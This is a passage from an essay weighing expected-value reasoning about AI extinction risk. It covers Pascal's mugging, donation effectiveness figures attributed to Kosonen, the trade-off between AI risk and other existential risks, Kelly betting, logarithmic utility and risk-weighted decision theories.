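These difficulties all arise with minute probabilities, and most estimates of AI risk are not minute. A 5% risk is 500 times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three. The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times the threshold, and the roughly 0.01% that Growiec and Prettner use to illustrate a very sceptical view is about equal to it. A government deciding whether to allow a superintelligence would therefore have to reject nearly all the published estimates to dismiss the danger as a Pascal's mugging. The estimates are unreliable, but that is a separate objection from the risk being too small to consider.

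But one person's effect on the risk may be tiny. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews objected to donating to AI safety on these grounds. People he met at a conference had said such work was enormously important however small its chance of success. He argued that to agree with them, he would have to know whether a donation's chance of saving humanity was nearer 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰, and that nobody could know this.

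*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argues that he gave no reason to think the chance was anywhere near that small. It quotes an estimate that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of changing the result, yet few people think that makes campaigning irrational. One commenter defended Matthews, saying that the evidence could not rule out any of the minute probabilities, so the case for donating rested on a lower limit that nobody had justified. The comparison with elections does not fully answer this objection, because the chance of changing an election can be estimated from how often past results were close.

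Kosonen's figures show what such a lower limit might look like. According to a *Summary* of her paper, she assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within a century and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. A $10,000 donation would then lower the probability of extinction by one in 10 billion. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, that would save 0.8 lives on average, compared with about 2.5 if the money went to a malaria charity. Safety work would save more lives only if future generations were counted too, though humanity would need to last just 265 years for that to happen.

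Kosonen chose her 0.1% to be conservative. If the risk is 5% and the same money removes the same share of it, the donation saves 40 lives on average, 16 times as many as the malaria charity, without counting anyone not yet born. The donor's chance of making the difference is still only one in 200 million, which Buffon would ignore but Monton would not. Nobody knows how much of the risk $1 billion would remove, so these figures show only that the case for safety work doesn't have to rely on astronomical numbers of future people.

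Kosonen also gives an example in which ignoring one's own small effect leads to disaster. An asteroid is approaching, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with a one in 100,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance of at least one hit is over 99.99%. But operators who ignored any chance below one in 10,000 would all save their ammunition, and the asteroid would strike. One reader of the summary objected that an operator controls only one system, so the group's chance of success is irrelevant to the operator's choice. Someone who maximises expected value can agree, because they would fire anyway. The example is a problem for people who ignore small probabilities.

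*On expected utility, part 2* suggests viewing a small probability as a larger one that applies only under certain conditions. For example, one chance in 200 million is the same as a 5% chance that applies in one situation out of ten million. If a researcher would gladly work for a 5% chance of saving humanity after learning they were in that situation, they have some reason to prepare for it in advance.

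Some arguments about AI do resemble the mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about the size of humanity's future and to the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than to magic. If the future is large enough, that argument can justify buying the pint, refusing to buy it, or almost anything else. A claim that a project deserves money because it might reduce extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ is no better, because it gives no reason to think the project is more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it.

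### Enormous stakes on both sides

The same problem arises when people compare building AI with never building it. AI might cause extinction, but it might also prevent extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose the value of the human future, *V*, is so large that nothing but survival matters. Let *p* be the probability that AI destroys that future, and *q* the probability that something else destroys it if nobody builds AI. If an AI that goes well removes all the other dangers, the net expected payoff is

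(1 − *p*)*V* − (1 − *q*)*V* = (*q* − *p*)*V*.

The payoff is positive if *q* is greater than *p*, negative if *p* is greater, and zero if they are equal. The size of the future affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better. Someone who argues that we must build AI, or must not, because the whole future is at stake has left out *p* or *q*, respectively.

Ord's estimates show how close the comparison can be. Kosonen quotes him as putting the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at one in six, and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten. If the risks are independent, those from everything except AI add up to about 7%, so even an AI that removed them all would have a payoff of about −0.03*V*. But the other risks continue after the century ends, and if they add up to 15% over a longer period, an AI that removed them all would have a payoff of +0.05*V*. AI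 could also make some of them worse, in which case it would not remove all of *q*.

A small error in either probability can therefore reverse the sign of an enormous expected payoff. If *p* and *q* are both tiny and guessed, the choice is like Pascal facing two muggers. One promises a vast reward if he hands over his wallet, the other promises the same if he keeps it, and he has no good reason to trust either one more. When the probabilities are several percent, people can at least look for evidence about which danger is larger.

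### Betting everything

The opposite objection is that maximizing expected value justifies risking everything too readily. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a reply to Aaronson's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that developing new technology is usually an excellent bet. But a sensible gambler never stakes everything on one bet, however good, and Alexander thinks that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means doing so.

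If a bet has a 60% chance of doubling your stake and a 40% chance of losing it, and you stake everything each round, your expected wealth after one round is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what you started with. After ten rounds it is 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2 times. But you keep anything only if you win all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. All the expected gain comes from that 0.6% chance of ending up with 1,024 times your original wealth.

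By the break-even formula, each of these bets is worth taking. If success doubles the value of the world and failure reduces it to nothing, the benefit equals the loss, so any risk of failure below 50% is acceptable. A civilisation that followed the formula through ten such inventions would almost certainly not survive.

The Kelly rule gives the share of their wealth a gambler should stake on a bet. For an even-money bet with a probability *w* of winning, the share is 2*w* − 1, which here is 20%. The table gives the results after ten rounds for different stakes, as multiples of starting wealth.

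| Share staked each round | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.16 | 63% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.5 | 1.22 | 63% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 0.71 | 38% |
| 100% | 6.2 | 0 | 0.6% |

Raising the stake always raises the average, but beyond 20% it lowers the median. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fixed share.

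This looks like a refutation of maximising expected value, but the rule also follows from a particular view of what wealth is worth. Suppose utility is the logarithm of wealth. A gambler who stakes a share *f* has an expected utility, compared with not betting, of

*w* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *w*/(1 + *f*) equals (1 − *w*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*w* − 1. Someone who follows the Kelly rule therefore maximises expected utility if each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to them. Alexander asks readers to suppose that every extra dollar is worth as much as the last. On that assumption, staking everything is the right choice, because the 0.6% chance of 1,024 times the wealth is worth more than a safer fortune. If that seems mad, it is probably because hardly anyone values money that way.

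Caution can also follow from planning ahead, even when every dollar counts equally. *A Comment on Expected Utility Theory* argues that expected utility handles the danger of ruin correctly if the calculation covers the whole series of choices. Suppose the casino will let you double your money but no more, and you can play for as long as you like. If you stake everything at once, you succeed 60% of the time. If you stake a tenth of your original wealth each round, you succeed about 98% of the time, and play lasts 48 rounds on average. Splitting the bet helps because the odds favour you in each round, so you are more likely to come out ahead over many rounds than in one.

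People can split some bets on AI too. They can release a weak system, see what happens and then decide about a stronger one, and the risk from most research projects is limited. A superintelligence that could take over the world is harder to divide, because there may be no way to risk only a small part of the world first. Refusing to build it also differs from keeping money out of a bet, because humanity would still be exposed to every other danger, with everyone living on one planet.

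Logarithmic utility also gives absurd answers when applied literally to extinction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if extinction counts as having zero wealth, no finite benefit could justify even a one-in-10-quadrillion risk of it. A mugger who claimed the power to destroy the world could then demand everything but the last penny. Extinction is possible whether or not people build AI, so both choices have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them.

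Jones's planner has log utility but still accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, because Jones doesn't treat death as zero consumption. In his model, extinction is only as bad as permanently cutting everyone's consumption to about a four-hundredth of its present level. Log utility alone therefore doesn't imply refusing every risk of extinction. The result depends on how bad people think extinction is, which also determines *L*.

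Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* defends the opposite attitude. Zhao argues that because each decision belongs to a longer series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value throughout the series. The reasoning is strongest when gains and losses add up. If you take 100 independent bets, each with a 60% chance of gaining one life and a 40% chance of losing one, you expect to save 20 lives, and the chance of a net loss is only about 2%. But extinction ends the series, so later successes can't make up for it.

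Some theories reject expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas describe one by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a cautious person gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. One version replaces the probability of success, 1 − *p*, with its square. Breaking even then requires (1 − *p*)² = *L*/(*B* + *L*). The highest acceptable risk falls from 50% to 29% when the loss equals the benefit, and from 10% to about 5% when the loss is nine times the benefit.

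Squaring the probability of success may suit people who think the formula gives ruin too little weight, but it makes fanaticism about disasters slightly worse, because it roughly doubles the weight of any very small chance of catastrophe. The one-in-a-quadrillion risk from the medical AI would then count as an expected loss of 200 million lives instead of 100 million.
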